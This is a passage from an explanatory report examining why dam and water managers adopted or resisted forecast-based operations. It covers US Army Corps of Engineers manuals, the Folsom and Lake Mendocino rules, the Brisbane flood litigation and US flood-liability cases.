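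Demand for climate information in Colorado fits this pattern. *Factors Influencing the Use of Climate Information by Colorado Municipal Water Managers* (Lowrey, Ray and Webb, 2009) reports that demand grew between 2004 and 2009, and attributes the growth to a severe drought that began in 2002 and made managers realise their supplies were vulnerable.

These results are evidence against the idea that managers use forecasts because they think them reliable. They are weaker evidence on whether actual reliability matters. If hardly any managers know how well forecasts perform, as the interviews suggest, their ratings are mostly guesses, and we shouldn't expect them to predict much. Feeling at risk is also different from fearing blame. A system that flooded recently is probably more exposed to floods, so its manager has more to gain from a warning, and the cost-loss rule would also predict greater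 use of forecasts there. The questionnaire covered forecasts, the system's vulnerability and managers' ability to use climate information, but it wasn't designed to measure how much blame they expected.

Feeling at risk is also not always enough to make managers use climate forecasts. Yarnal, Heasley and colleagues (2006), in *The potential use of climate forecasts by community water system managers*, interviewed managers of large Pennsylvania systems that depend on surface water. The survey had identified managers of the largest systems as the most likely users, but the interviewees did not use climate forecasts for planning even in an extreme drought, though they could imagine circumstances in which they would consider it. The survey had asked about weather and climate forecasts together, so feeling at risk may lead managers to check the forecast for the coming days without changing their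 view of seasonal outlooks.

Routine may explain part of this. Yarnal and colleagues suggest that many managers will not be interested in a national map of expected rainfall but will pay attention to a state drought index that points to a possible official drought watch. Members of the team therefore converted seasonal forecasts for South Carolina into the probability of reaching the drought levels that trigger water restrictions. Managers already have to respond to those triggers, so this kind of forecast fits an existing procedure. The team expected the change to make managers more likely to use the forecasts but did not report measuring whether it did.

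### What operators remember

Researchers can also infer motives from what operators did. In *Homo Juridicus, Homo Heuristicus, and Homo Anticipans*, Gautam, Park and colleagues (2025) built a model based on Lake Mendocino, with simulated operators who strictly followed the rule curve, used rules of thumb based on past experience, looked ahead with forecasts, or combined these approaches. The simulated operators who best matched real behaviour worked within the rule curve but expected the most severe events of the past to happen again.

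In the simulations, this habit gradually adapted the reservoir to the dominant extreme. At Lake Mendocino that was drought, so operators became better prepared for shortages and more vulnerable to floods. Adding forecasts to the operating rules could offset this.

A simpler model by several of the same researchers shows how such an inference works. *Weathering water extremes and cognitive biases in a changing climate*, by Garcia, Yu and colleagues, simulated the lake's storage from 1995 to 2020 with four versions of the operator. One strictly followed rules, setting releases based on how far the lake was from the rule curve and how quickly that gap was changing. The other three also responded to the accumulated damage from past floods and shortages, giving most weight to the most severe, the most frequent or the most recent disasters. The rule-follower matched the real record worst. In 2007,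 for example, the real lake stayed above the curve during the spring transition from March to May, possibly because of an earlier drought.

The two models differ on which memories matter. In the 2025 study, memories of severe events gave the close match, whereas Garcia and colleagues found that memories of frequent and recent events gave plausible matches. Garcia and colleagues say they were not trying to prove that any particular bias was present. Their three alternative operators also had an extra term in the equation, which gives a model more freedom to fit the data whether or not real operators think that way. An operator who kept water in spring because the forecast was dry could have produced the same storage record as one who kept it because they remembered a drought. The record also combines the decisions of two agencies, the Corps and the water supplier.

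If the memory explanation is right, it complicates the blame explanation. An operator who wanted only to avoid blame would follow the curve exactly, because it would be hard to defend having kept the lake above the curve before a flood. The operators at Lake Mendocino seem to have taken that risk in some springs, although they followed the rule when they released water in December 2012, even though this meant losing water.

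### Weak forecasts and stated reasons

The forecasts that the interviewed managers rejected were poor. They had a slightly better than 50 per cent chance of correctly predicting whether temperature and rainfall would be above, at or below average, and they covered regions of several states. A water official in southern California explained that rain could fall in one canyon and miss the next. *Policy implications of climate forecasts for water resources management* (Callahan, Miles and Fluharty, 1999) had already found that managers in the Pacific Northwest used climate forecasts only as background, partly because forecast skill was low. Rayner and colleagues themselves doubted that relying on the forecasts of the time would have left society better off, because one bad drought or flood could have wiped out the gains from more efficient operation.

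Managers' ignorance of forecast skill is also weaker evidence than it appears, because people have little reason to learn how accurate a forecast is if they can't act on it. The interviewees described contracts, water rights, regulations and fixed pipes that left them little room to act. Several suppliers said they could gain far more by replacing leaky pipes.

Rayner and colleagues discount what managers said about reliability, yet their evidence that managers fear blame comes largely from the same people in the same interviews. A better test would compare agencies that have similar dams and forecasts but face different penalties for failure, or follow one agency before and after the Corps endorses a method, but none of these studies does either.

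*Are forecasts still for wimps?* (2017) comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Members of the original team returned to the same organisations in the Pacific Northwest more than 15 years later and found that forecasts of three to five days had become an important part of water decisions, even though most users had little idea how forecasters produced them. Seasonal forecasts still served mostly as background. The difference in accuracy probably explains why the short-range forecasts became routine and the seasonal ones did not. Fear of blame doesn't explain that difference in use, though it could explain why adoption took so long.

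The blame table also assumes that the manager can choose between the old method and the new one. An operator bound by a rule curve doesn't have that choice, so blame can't explain why that operator ignores a forecast on a given day. It may help explain why so few people ask for a change to the curve.

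## The case that operating rules forbid it

The operator of a federally regulated dam may not use forecasts simply because they have to follow the rule curve, as at Lake Mendocino in December 2012. But the Corps writes the manuals that contain these curves, so we also need to explain why it kept rules that didn't take forecasts into account.

### What makes a manual binding

For dams that the Corps does not own, the manual's force comes mainly from section 7 of the Flood Control Act of 1944. It requires the Army to regulate flood storage at every reservoir built even partly with federal money for flood control or navigation, and it requires operators to follow those regulations. Under the rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, operators must keep the flood space available and release any water that enters it as fast as they safely can without exceeding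 the flow limits downstream. When an owner refuses to comply, the Corps sends a letter stating that the owner is violating federal regulations, and it can then act to enforce them.

At Corps dams, the manual is an instruction from the operators' own agency. Galaitsi and colleagues, most of whom work for the Corps, describe following it as a legal duty.

*Additional Steps Needed for Review and Revision of Water Control Manuals*, a 2016 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 707 dams that the Corps owned and another 134 where it controlled only the flood operations. The 134 include large Bureau of Reclamation dams such as Folsom, Shasta and Hoover. They also include California's state-owned Oroville Dam, which must reserve up to 750,000 acre-feet, about a fifth of its capacity, for floods. A federal hydropower licence can impose similar duties on a private dam. The Tennessee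 Valley Authority, a federal power company, is largely exempt, and the Corps may also exempt reservoirs with less than 12,500 acre-feet of flood or navigation storage.

These rules govern the flood space. Below the rule curve, a water supplier can respond to forecasts as far as its contracts, water rights and environmental duties allow.

### Permission to depart from the manual

An operator who wants to keep water above the curve can ask for a deviation, which is temporary permission to depart from the manual. The local Corps district analyses the risks, and the commander of the regional division approves or rejects the request. If another body owns the dam and wants a prolonged deviation, it must first investigate the proposal jointly with the Corps. An owner may act without approval only in an emergency, to protect the dam or avoid another serious hazard, and a dry midwinter forecast is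 unlikely to count as one. An owner who does so must report the action immediately and justify it in writing the same day.

GAO reports that in December 2014 the Corps approved a deviation from a California dam's operating rules so that the dam could store water from a rainstorm during the drought. The operators at Lake Mendocino would have needed the same kind of permission to keep their water two years earlier.

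The regulation that GAO reviewed required a revised manual when a deviation lasted more than three years, but the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers has used deviations for longer than that. Its *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025) lists major deviations at the lake for every water year from 2019 to 2026.

### How the Corps revises a manual

A lasting change requires a new manual. Forbis (2020), in *Water Control Manual Update Process*, described the technical work from the position of head of water management in the Corps's Sacramento District:

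1. The district sets a schedule, assigns responsibilities and holds workshops with the organisations affected.
2. Engineers estimate how often floods of different sizes occur, and prepare test floods using artificial storms and hindcasts.
3. They model how the reservoir operates now and record the environmental conditions that the new rule might change.
4. They model alternative rules.

A substantial change also requires an environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which involves other federal agencies and lets the public comment. A Corps regulation reproduced on the legal site FindLaw requires the district to explain the proposed change at least 30 days before a public meeting. Corps headquarters then comments on the draft manual, and the regional division approves it.

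The cost of revising a manual varies widely. One district told GAO that it had spent about $100,000 revising a single section. Another had spent over $10 million and more than 25 years on a manual covering several projects, mainly because of lawsuits. Most of the district officials GAO interviewed said that revisions often ranked below work such as equipment and levee repairs, so the revisions might not get funded. Corps headquarters did not track which manuals needed revision, and only two people there oversaw the operation of all the Corps's water projects, among other duties.

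Manuals can therefore remain in force long after their assumptions have failed. The manuals for Oroville and New Bullards Bar, another large Californian dam, assume flood storage in a third reservoir that was never built.

### Why bind operators to a fixed rule

There are good reasons to bind a dam operator to a rule set in advance, although critics such as Stanford Water in the West object in *Adapting to Change* that old rule curves ignore weather forecasts, which have greatly improved.

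One reason for a binding limit is that the organisation that gains from storing more water may not pay for flood damage. In the earlier example, with water worth $2 million and a possible flood costing $2 billion, the break-even chance of a flood was 0.1 per cent. But a supplier that would bear only 1 per cent of the damage, or $20 million, would gain on average by keeping the water whenever the chance of a flood was below 10 per cent. Even with an excellent forecast, the supplier could take a risk a hundred times greater than the public should accept. A binding limit protects the people downstream, who have no say in the daily decision.

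A fixed rule also settles this conflict before a storm arrives. Without one, the supplier and the flood agency might have to argue over a forecast while the lake is rising. The Corps, the dam's owner and the operating agency all sign the diagram that shows how much space to keep empty. If they can't agree, the Corps's plan applies until they do. Under the regulation reproduced by FindLaw, the Corps should, as far as practicable, write rules that an owner can follow without asking the Corps to interpret them during operations.

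Inspectors need only the date, the lake level and the releases to check compliance. To check a decision based on a forecast, they would also need the forecast the operator had at the time and some standard for judging the response to it.

Fixed rules are also useful when equipment fails. Each manual must include instructions for the operator at the dam to follow if an emergency cuts communications. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' technical pamphlet *EP 1110-2-9* (1994) recommends simple curves and rules as a backup to flood forecasting when power is lost. For example, an operator could set the outflow based on how fast the reservoir is filling, without a weather model.

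These are strong arguments for a binding rule, but they don't show that the rule must ignore forecasts. A manual can specify which forecast to use, how much space each predicted inflow requires, and which fixed curve applies if the forecast is unavailable. Inspectors could check compliance with such a rule as long as the agency kept its old forecasts. The arguments are stronger against a manual that lets the operator decide how to respond.

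### From permission to instruction

In May 2016 the Corps added a sentence on forecasts to its regulation on water control. As Talbot and Yeates quote it, operators may use forecasts "for planning future operations", but releases should follow the operating plan based on observed conditions "to the extent practicable". Talbot and Yeates treat this as permission to use forecasts in operations, but acknowledge that the Corps did not define how to do so. The permission was narrow because releases were still supposed to follow the plan, so an operator with an old manual still had to follow its curve.

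Congress went further in the *Thomas R. Carper Water Resources Development Act* of 2024. Under Section 1162, the Corps must include forecast-informed operations "to the maximum extent practicable" whenever it updates a manual, including manuals for dams that it regulates but does not own. The Corps now needs a reason to leave forecasts out, whereas the 2016 regulation required it to follow observed conditions as far as practicable.

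However, the duty applies only when the Corps updates a manual and Congress provides the money. The section sets no deadline for updates and does not override other laws on reservoir operation. Section 1165 may help with the cost, since it lets the Corps accept money from non-federal bodies to revise the operating documents of certain federal reservoirs. A supplier that expects to gain from a new rule could therefore help pay for the revision. Section 1164 allows a pilot programme in California, Nevada and Arizona that lets the Corps make water supply a dam's main purpose during a drought emergency. In the pilot, the Corps must use forecasts as far as practicable and may not put supply first when an expected flood requires otherwise.

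The Act also requires the Corps to issue "clear and concise guidelines" for writing forecasts into manuals. In July 2026, Talbot and Yeates said a bulletin on the lessons so far and the routes to adoption would appear later that year.

Senate committee leaders released another water bill in July 2026 (Willson, 2026, *Senate releases bipartisan water projects bill*), and the House passed its own version in September (Walton, 2026, *Federal Water Tap, September 21, 2026*). No section heading under general provisions in the *Water Resources Development Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) mentions forecast-informed operations, but the duty created in 2024 does not depend on a new bill.

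### Folsom Dam's forecast-based manual

The Corps had written forecasts into one manual before Congress told it to. On 12 June 2019, Corps and Bureau of Reclamation officials signed a new manual for Folsom Dam, replacing one from 1987. A Corps official at the ceremony told DVIDS that it was "the first time we've used forecast-informed decision-making to shape operations".

The dam's new spillway made this possible. Before it opened, a flood would fill 30 per cent of the flood space before operators could release water at the target rate of 115,000 cubic feet per second, according to Forbis (2019), in *Forecast-Based Operations at Folsom Dam and Lake*. The new spillway's gates are about 50 feet lower than the main ones, so operators can release large amounts of water while the lake is still fairly low.

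The manual requires operators to keep at least 400,000 acre-feet of space empty in winter, and to empty up to another 200,000 depending on forecasts. Operators take a deliberately high value from the National Weather Service's ensemble of inflow forecasts, one that the inflow has a 75 per cent chance of staying below. The higher this value, the more space they must provide. The slides of the *Folsom Joint Federal Project Forecast Operations Study* also give a rule for releases, under which operators increase the release if the predicted volume exceeds 300,000 acre-feet and otherwise leave it unchanged.

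Forbis also reported how low a forecast the operators could have used and still controlled a flood. In a simulated 100-year flood shaped like the one in 1986, they could keep to the 115,000 target using a value that inflow had only a 35 per cent chance of staying below. For a flood shaped like the one in 1997, even a 5 per cent value was enough. The 75 per cent value therefore leaves a considerable margin for forecasts that are too low. Under the manual, the Corps can change this percentage as it reassesses forecast skill.

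Talbot and Yeates nevertheless call Lake Mendocino's 2025 manual the first to "formally incorporate FIRO flexibility". Both claims to be first can be true if "flexibility" means discretion to store water in the flood pool. At Folsom, operators must provide more than the minimum flood space when heavy inflow is forecast, but they can never provide less because the forecast is dry. Lake Mendocino's manual lets the Corps keep water in space that the old curve would have required it to empty. Folsom's manual also came out of the spillway project, while Lake Mendocino's came out of the FIRO research programme. But the distinction is narrow, and the Water Education Foundation described Folsom as a FIRO project in 2020. Folsom's manual made forecasts part of a binding rule before Lake Mendocino's did.

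### What the rules leave unexplained

The rules explain why an operator releases water on a particular day, but not why the Corps took so long to change them. The regulation reproduced by FindLaw lists improvements in technology among the reasons to revise a manual, as did the 2014 version that GAO reviewed. Section 7 doesn't require a curve based on the calendar. CW3E's *Hydrologic engineering management plan (HEMP)*, the technical plan for testing forecast-based rules, required every option to comply with the Corps's existing regulations, so the researchers who planned the tests evidently did not think those regulations ruled out forecasts.

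The Corps approved Lake Mendocino's manual on 8 October 2025, more than nine years after the 2016 permission. Formal procedure accounts for only part of that time. The Corps now expects a full study of whether forecasts can safely guide a dam's operation to take about four years, and an expedited one about two. Public comment on Lake Mendocino's draft environmental assessment closed on 16 August 2025, 53 days before the approval. Much of the earlier work went into showing that a forecast-based rule would be safe, which suggests that the Corps's desire for proof delayed approval more than any lack of legal authority did.

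Folsom's manual took only three years from the 2016 permission, but work on it had begun earlier. The Corps also had to revise the manual anyway because of the new spillway, and adding forecasts to a revision already under way is much easier than finding the money to start one. Even so, slides published by the California Water and Environmental Modeling Forum (CWEMF, 2025) list the Corps's "hesitation to formally update operations" to use forecasts among the challenges at Folsom. Because the Corps writes the rules itself, a legal ban would not explain this hesitation.

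Manuals don't always determine what operators do. Officials in one district told GAO that they ran several projects differently from the approved plans without requesting deviations. They relied on handwritten notes and staff knowledge, and kept one reservoir 22 feet higher than its plan allowed because sediment had built up in it. This is limited evidence that operators could also have departed from their plans to use forecasts. Anyone can measure the sediment later and confirm that the operators were right, but an operator who kept water because of a dry forecast would have no such defence if a storm arrived.

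Managers with no flood manual to follow also neglected forecasts. Few of the community water systems surveyed in Pennsylvania and South Carolina probably had a federally regulated flood pool. Yet managers of large Pennsylvania systems did not plan with climate forecasts, even in an extreme drought. These forecasts were seasonal, and contracts or water rights may also have limited what the managers could do. Still, removing the rule curve evidently would not make every agency use forecasts.

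If manuals were the main obstacle, forecast-based rules should now spread as the Corps revises the manuals under the 2024 Act. Talbot and Yeates reported that by July 2026 only one of the programme's pilot sites, Lake Mendocino, had a completed manual update, although studies of whether forecasts could guide operations were complete at several others.

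## The case that fear of liability decides, and the Brisbane flood litigation

An agency that can write forecasts into its manual may still hesitate if a court could make it pay for a flood that follows. This differs from the fear of blame discussed above because the penalty depends on legal tests that anyone can read. The Brisbane flood litigation, which concerns Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane in the Australian state of Queensland, shows how such tests work. Property owners sued after the flood of January 2011, complaining that the dam's engineers had failed to act on forecasts. Fear of liability as a reason to reject forecasts would lead us to expect the opposite complaint, that the engineers had acted on them.

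### A manual based on predicted levels

Wivenhoe's water supply pool holds 1,165 billion litres (about 944,000 acre-feet) and reaches 67 metres above sea level. The flood pool above it is slightly larger. The dam controls only about half of the Brisbane River's catchment, because two large tributaries, Lockyer Creek and the Bremer River, join the river below the dam. Water from the dam takes about 16 hours to reach the suburb of Moggill, near the mouth of the Bremer, and another 10 to reach the city centre. The engineers therefore had to choose a release before they knew how much water the tributaries would add to it.

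Ford and Gardner (2021), in *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision*, set out the manual's priorities. The safety of the dam came first, followed by protecting urban areas, limiting disruption to rural life, ending the flood with a full supply pool, and protecting plants and animals along the river. The manual divided flood operations into four strategies. The choice among them depended on the level that the engineers *predicted* the lake would reach:

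- **W1, above 67.25 metres:** keep the low rural bridges open, which limits the river's flow to about 1,900 cubic metres per second.
- **W2, above 68.5 metres, with flows downstream expected to stay below damaging levels:** shift from protecting bridges to protecting the city.
- **W3, above 68.5 metres, with flows downstream expected to reach damaging levels:** protect the city by keeping the flow at Moggill below 4,000 cubic metres per second.
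- **W4, above 74 metres:** protect the dam. At 75.7 metres, the first of three emergency embankments would start to wash away, and nobody could control the water that escaped.

The choice between W1 and W3 mattered a great deal because raising the river's flow from 1,900 to 4,000 cubic metres per second would let the engineers release up to 181 billion litres more each day, about 15 per cent of the flood pool. Water from the tributaries would use up some of that allowance, so the engineers could release the most water before the storm reached the tributaries.

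The manual also barred the engineers from opening the spillway gates for flood control until the lake rose above 67.25 metres, whatever the forecast.

### The flood of January 2011

Storms in December 2010 soaked the catchment and filled part of the flood pool. By 2 January the engineers had released enough water to bring the lake down to 67.10 metres. Ford and Gardner's account gives the conditions they faced over the following week:

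| Date | Lake level | Rain forecast | Engineers' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | 67.10 m | 2–10 mm over four days | Closed the gates and declared the flood over |
| 3 January | Below 67.25 m | Up to 150 mm over three days | Did not declare a new flood event |
| 6 January | 67.31 m | Up to 150 mm over two days | Declared a flood event but delayed releases |
| 7 January | 68.12 m by evening | 155–350 mm over five days | Began releases at about 3 pm |
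| 9 January | 68.7 m by evening | 50–300 mm over four days | Held releases at about 1,400 cubic metres per second |

Closing the gates on 2 January also allowed volunteers to rescue lungfish from the pool below the spillway. On 6 January the engineers waited for high water from Lockyer Creek to pass, because they wanted to keep a bridge open. The forecast on the morning of 9 January was for 40 to 60 millimetres of rain in the next 24 hours, but more than 140 fell. At 9 pm that day, a simulation that included the latest forecast rain predicted that the lake would reach 75.11 metres.

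Early on 10 January, a manager at Brisbane City Council warned the engineers that flood damage would begin at 3,500 cubic metres per second, not at the 4,000 given in the manual. For about five hours, the engineers did not open the gates any further. Meanwhile, the inflow to the lake reached about 10,000 cubic metres per second, and after a lull it rose higher still on 11 January. By then the lake was above 74 metres and the engineers had to protect the dam. They raised the release to 7,464 cubic metres per second that evening, and the lake stopped rising at 74.97 metres, 73 centimetres below the level that would trigger the first emergency embankment.

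The river peaked at Moggill on 12 January at about 10,700 cubic metres per second. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019) attributes between 39 and 51 per cent of the peak to water from Wivenhoe. Better operation of the dam could have reduced the flood but not prevented it. According to Ford and Gardner, the tributaries alone would have produced a peak of about 5,800, well above the damaging level. The best alternative operation that expert witnesses proposed, using only information available at the time, would have produced about 8,300.

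### The trial judgment of 2019

A family company that owned a flooded sports shop brought the case on behalf of about 6,870 people and businesses. It sued in New South Wales, probably because Queensland had no procedure for class actions at the time. The three defendants employed the four flood engineers between them. Seqwater, which owned the dam, employed two. SunWater, a government-owned company that Seqwater had hired to manage floods, employed the senior engineer, and the State of Queensland employed the fourth.

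In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the Supreme Court of New South Wales found the engineers negligent and held their three employers responsible. The trial judge, Justice Beech-Jones, reasoned that a competent flood engineer had to follow the manual, which "unambiguously and stubbornly" required the use of rainfall forecasts to predict the lake's level. The manual mentioned rainfall forecasts twelve times, yet the engineers never chose a strategy or increased a release because of forecast rain.

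The engineers had instead based their releases on rain that had already fallen, and planned no more than 12 to 15 hours ahead. The judge found this approach inconsistent as well as too short-sighted. In effect, they assumed that no more rain would fall above the dam, but reduced releases because more might fall below it. They also assumed that the rain downstream would soon stop, so that they could release the stored water later. So they underestimated how much water they had to release and overestimated how easily they could release it.

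The defendants argued that forecasts were far too uncertain to determine releases. They had some basis for this, since the four-day forecast of 2 January was for at most 10 millimetres, and by the next day forecasters expected up to 150. The engineers said they had used forecasts for general awareness and to decide when to reduce releases. But the judge thought the manual had largely settled the argument about accuracy, because it described forecasts as uncertain but still required engineers to use them, while dealing with the flood's dangers in order of priority. A competent engineer could not refuse to follow the manual merely because they disagreed with it.

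Queensland law also protects professionals who act in a way that many respected colleagues accept as competent practice. The defendants called experts to show that dam operators elsewhere relied only on rain that had already fallen. The judge found no such general practice in Australia. The evidence showed that the people who write a dam's manual usually decide whether to use forecasts, so an engineer could not justify ignoring one manual by pointing to the practice under another.

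Some of the engineers' decisions could not be justified even if the manual were read as ignoring forecasts. They kept trying to save the bridges after the observed level passed 68.5 metres on the morning of 8 January, although the manual then required them to give more weight to protecting the city. The judge found that they never deliberately flooded a bridge by increasing releases. He also noted that the previous manual had based strategies on observed levels, and that the engineers had helped write the new one. He therefore treated their decisions as a systematic failure to apply the manual rather than as mistakes made under pressure.

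The judge held that a competent engineer had to use the four-day forecast and allow for its uncertainty. The one-day forecast was the most accurate but covered too little time for the decisions at Wivenhoe, and the judge agreed that an engineer could reasonably reject the eight-day forecast as unreliable. The owners' main expert, the civil engineer Ronald Christensen, simulated ten alternative ways to operate the dams. Lawyers cross-examined him for 22 days, and the judge accepted three of the simulations.

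He was more cautious about letting the lake fall into the water supply pool to make room for a storm. In the conditions of January 2011, a competent engineer would have done this if necessary, but would have released only as much of that pool as the rain in the one-day forecast would replace. The engineers could therefore have used the longer forecast to prepare for a flood and the more accurate one-day forecast to protect the city's drinking water.

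In a later judgment, the judge assigned 50 per cent of the liability to Seqwater, 30 per cent to SunWater and 20 per cent to the State. Ford and Gardner put the total compensation at about 800 million Australian dollars. Maurice Blackburn, the law firm that represented the property owners, reports that the court approved a settlement of $440 million with SunWater and the State in May 2021, which covered their combined half of the liability. Seqwater continued its appeal.

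### Why the appeal succeeded

On 8 September 2021 the New South Wales Court of Appeal reversed the finding against Seqwater. The court based its decision on the legal standard for judging a public authority and on the way engineers should predict the lake's level under the manual.

The trial judge had asked whether the engineers took the care that a reasonable person in their position would have taken. The Court of Appeal instead applied section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act, which protects a public authority unless it acted so unreasonably that no such authority could properly consider its conduct reasonable. The trial judge had declined to apply this section, partly because he attributed the negligence to the individual engineers, who were not public authorities. The appeal judges reasoned that Seqwater could control floods only through its staff, so the same standard should apply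 to both.

The court's explanation of the difference, as quoted by Hearsay, an Australian legal publication, divides conduct into four categories:

| Conduct | Liable under the ordinary standard? | Liable under section 36? |
|---|---|---|
| The preferred or correct course, even if it causes foreseeable harm | No | No |
| An error of judgement that is still reasonable | No | No |
| Something a reasonable person taking precautions would not have done | Yes | No |
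| Something no such authority could consider reasonable | Yes | Yes |

Section 36 therefore makes a difference only in the third row, where an engineer might fail to take reasonable care in using a forecast without making the authority liable.

Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*, a note by the Queensland government's lawyers, explains that the appeal decision gave public authorities more protection. In 2014 a Queensland judge had limited section 36 to breaches of duties imposed by statute, so it did not cover ordinary negligence claims. Crown Law also notes that the appeal judges considered it relevant that Seqwater's own engineers had followed the strategy set by the senior engineer, who worked for SunWater.

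The two courts disagreed about what the manual meant by a predicted lake level. The trial judge thought engineers should calculate it as if they would release no water. The appeal judges thought the calculation should include the releases the engineers were making, because it made little sense to consider uncertain future rain but ignore outflows they controlled.

A simulation that the duty engineer ran on 6 January predicted that the lake would peak at 68.51 metres if the engineers released nothing. That was just above 68.5 metres, the level at which the priority began to shift from bridges to the city, so the trial judge's method would require a higher strategy than W1. If the engineers included even a modest release, the predicted peak would fall below 68.5 metres and they could stay with W1. The trial judge's reading thus tended to push them towards larger releases, sometimes to protect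 the city when it was in no danger. Maurice Blackburn gives this as one of the appeal court's reasons for rejecting that reading.

The choice of standard also affected how each court viewed particular days. The trial judge thought the engineers should have kept draining the lake after 2 January because the catchment was wet and the weather volatile. The appeal judges found it reasonable to stop, because the manual allowed the lake to remain slightly above 67 metres for environmental reasons when the outlook was favourable. When the outlook worsened the next day, the engineers could not open the gates until the lake passed 67.25 metres, so declaring a new flood event would have done little more than staff the operations centre.

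The appeal judges agreed that conditions late on 7 January supported a move to W2 or W3, but not that every competent engineer would have made it. The forecasts that the trial judge relied on had arrived only at 6 pm that day. The appeal judges also excused the delay on 10 January, because the council had warned of millions of dollars of damage and the manual's figure of 4,000 cubic metres per second was "scarcely precise".

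The appeal court read the manual as practical guidance for engineers, which gave them more room for judgement than the trial judge had allowed. But the court did not give them permission to ignore forecasts. Maurice Blackburn reports that it rejected Seqwater's separate ground of appeal on weather forecasts. Seqwater had also dropped its argument that it owed the property owners no duty of care.

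On 12 April 2022, the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal by the property owners. According to Hearsay, the court said only that the case was not a suitable one for considering section 36, so it did not endorse the Court of Appeal's reasoning. The settlement with SunWater and the State remained in place, so the property owners recovered about half of their losses. The defendant with the largest share of the original liability paid them no damages.

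### How a written rule changes the defence

If the engineers had made large releases on 7 January and the storm had missed, they would have cut off rural communities by flooding bridges, and might have wasted drinking water soon after a long drought. The people affected could have criticised them for trusting an uncertain forecast. But the engineers would have had a good defence, because the manual's instructions were to consider forecasts and to put the city ahead of the bridges.

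Under the previous manual, which was based on observed levels, the same release would have been harder to defend and waiting for the rain would have been easier to defend, even with an equally good forecast. The same reasoning applies to any other source of advice, including an AI adviser, because a court will ask whether the operator had permission or a duty to follow it.

Queensland's dam safety law gave Seqwater a further reason to follow the manual. If a dam owner followed the manual's procedures, acted honestly and was not negligent, the State would take on any liability the owner would otherwise have had for the resulting damage. An owner could therefore lose this protection by ignoring a forecast that the manual told it to use.

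Adding forecasts to a manual protects operators who follow them but creates a legal risk for those who don't. An agency that worries about liability may therefore prefer to leave forecasts out, or to permit their use without requiring it. Permitting their use makes it harder for a claimant to prove that the operator broke a rule, but a court could still ask whether a reasonable operator would have acted on the forecast. An individual operator may be safer with a clear instruction than with discretion, provided that they can follow it under pressure.

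### The Yakima forecast of 1977

The opposite error occurred in the Yakima valley in Washington State during the drought of 1977. The federal Bureau of Reclamation forecast that the river would have too little water for many of the valley's farmers. Those with weaker water rights expected severe cuts, and farmers took costly measures such as drilling wells. The river ended up carrying enough water for all the farmers and livestock owners, whatever their rights.

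Many of the farmers joined a $20 million lawsuit against the Bureau and the federal government, but they eventually dropped it because the government was immune from the claim. The Bureau's streamflow model had not been tested in a severe drought before 1977, so its earlier performance gave the farmers little idea of how accurate it would be in one.

The Yakima farmers sued the agency that issued the forecast, whereas the Brisbane property owners sued agencies whose engineers hadn't acted on one. Fear of either kind of claim could discourage the use of forecasts, but it would affect different people. A forecaster might hesitate to publish a forecast, or might state more uncertainty, while a dam operator might stick to the existing rule. The Yakima forecast also covered a whole season, so the farmers had to spend money months before they could know whether it was right.

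### Immunity and property claims in the United States

American law gives the federal government broader protection from negligence claims over floods than Queensland law gives its public authorities. The Flood Control Act of 1928 shields the United States from liability for damage by floods or floodwater. A homeowner downstream of a Corps dam generally can't recover money just by proving that the operator misread a forecast. The Act doesn't give state, local or private dam owners this immunity.

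But the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Repeated flooding can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the land, because the government has in effect acquired a right to put water on it. The owner doesn't have to prove that the operator was careless. Such claims arose from a flood operation at Addicks and Barker, two dams west of Houston.

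The Corps completed the dams in 1948 to protect Houston. It bought only part of the land behind them that a very large storm would flood, because it expected to save more in interest than it would lose in damage. In August 2017 Hurricane Harvey dropped about 31 inches of rain on the two catchments in four days. The government owned enough land to hold water up to 103.1 feet behind Addicks and 95 feet behind Barker, according to the Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2026). The water reached 109.1 and 101.6 feet and flooded private homes.

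In *Ablan v. US* (2025), the Federal Circuit appeals court upheld a 2019 ruling that the government had taken a permanent right to flood these upstream properties. The Corps had known or should have known from the start that a large enough storm would flood them, and the court accepted that such storms would return. One flood could therefore be enough to establish a taking. The court also held that the Flood Control Act does not bar such claims and rejected the government's argument that the flooding was necessary in an emergency.

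The lower court had awarded $454,535 in total for six test properties. The appeals court upheld part of this but told the lower court to reconsider the rest, including compensation for lost rent and for people who had to leave their homes. In April 2026, the appeals court denied the government a rehearing. The Chief Justice then gave the government until 4 September to seek a further appeal, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket for its requests for more time, *United States, Applicant v. Christina Banker, et al* (2026). In July the government was still studying the ruling's "legal and practical ramifications" and had not decided whether to appeal.

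On 22 April, the Court of Federal Claims also ruled for owners downstream of the dams, deciding that releases during the storm had taken their property (ELR, *In re Downstream Addicks and Barker (Texas) Flood-Controlled Reservoirs*, 2026). The court found that the properties flooded more than they would have if the Corps had kept the gates closed. The test case could affect thousands of homeowners (Lee, *Army Corps made Texas flooding damage worse, federal judge says*, 2026).

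The Corps thus faces claims both for holding water and for releasing it, as Marzulla Law, which has represented owners in this litigation, also notes in *Court of Federal Claims finds takings liability for downstream flooding*. These claims don't depend on whether the operators used a forecast well. The upstream liability came largely from a decision in the 1940s about how much land to buy, and an excellent forecast of Harvey would not have changed who owned the land.

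A forecast-based rule could still affect the risk of such claims. If it regularly led operators to flood private land, the owners might seek compensation even if it reduced total flood damage. It could also reduce the government's exposure by allowing operators to release water early and avoid flooding those properties. In general, an agency that must pay for the damage it causes, whether or not it was careless, has more reason to compare the total losses from each option, while one that escapes liability by following its manual has more reason to concentrate on following it.

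### Does liability change what operators do?

Court judgments can show when an operator is liable, but not how the risk of a lawsuit affects the operator's decisions. As with blame, measuring that effect would require comparing similar dams, or the same dams before and after a change, and none of the studies described earlier does this. The 2021 appeal allows a before-and-after comparison because it gave Queensland's public authorities more protection from liability. If liability had been discouraging operators from using forecasts, they should have started to rely on them more after the ruling, provided that their manuals and forecasts had not changed at the same time.

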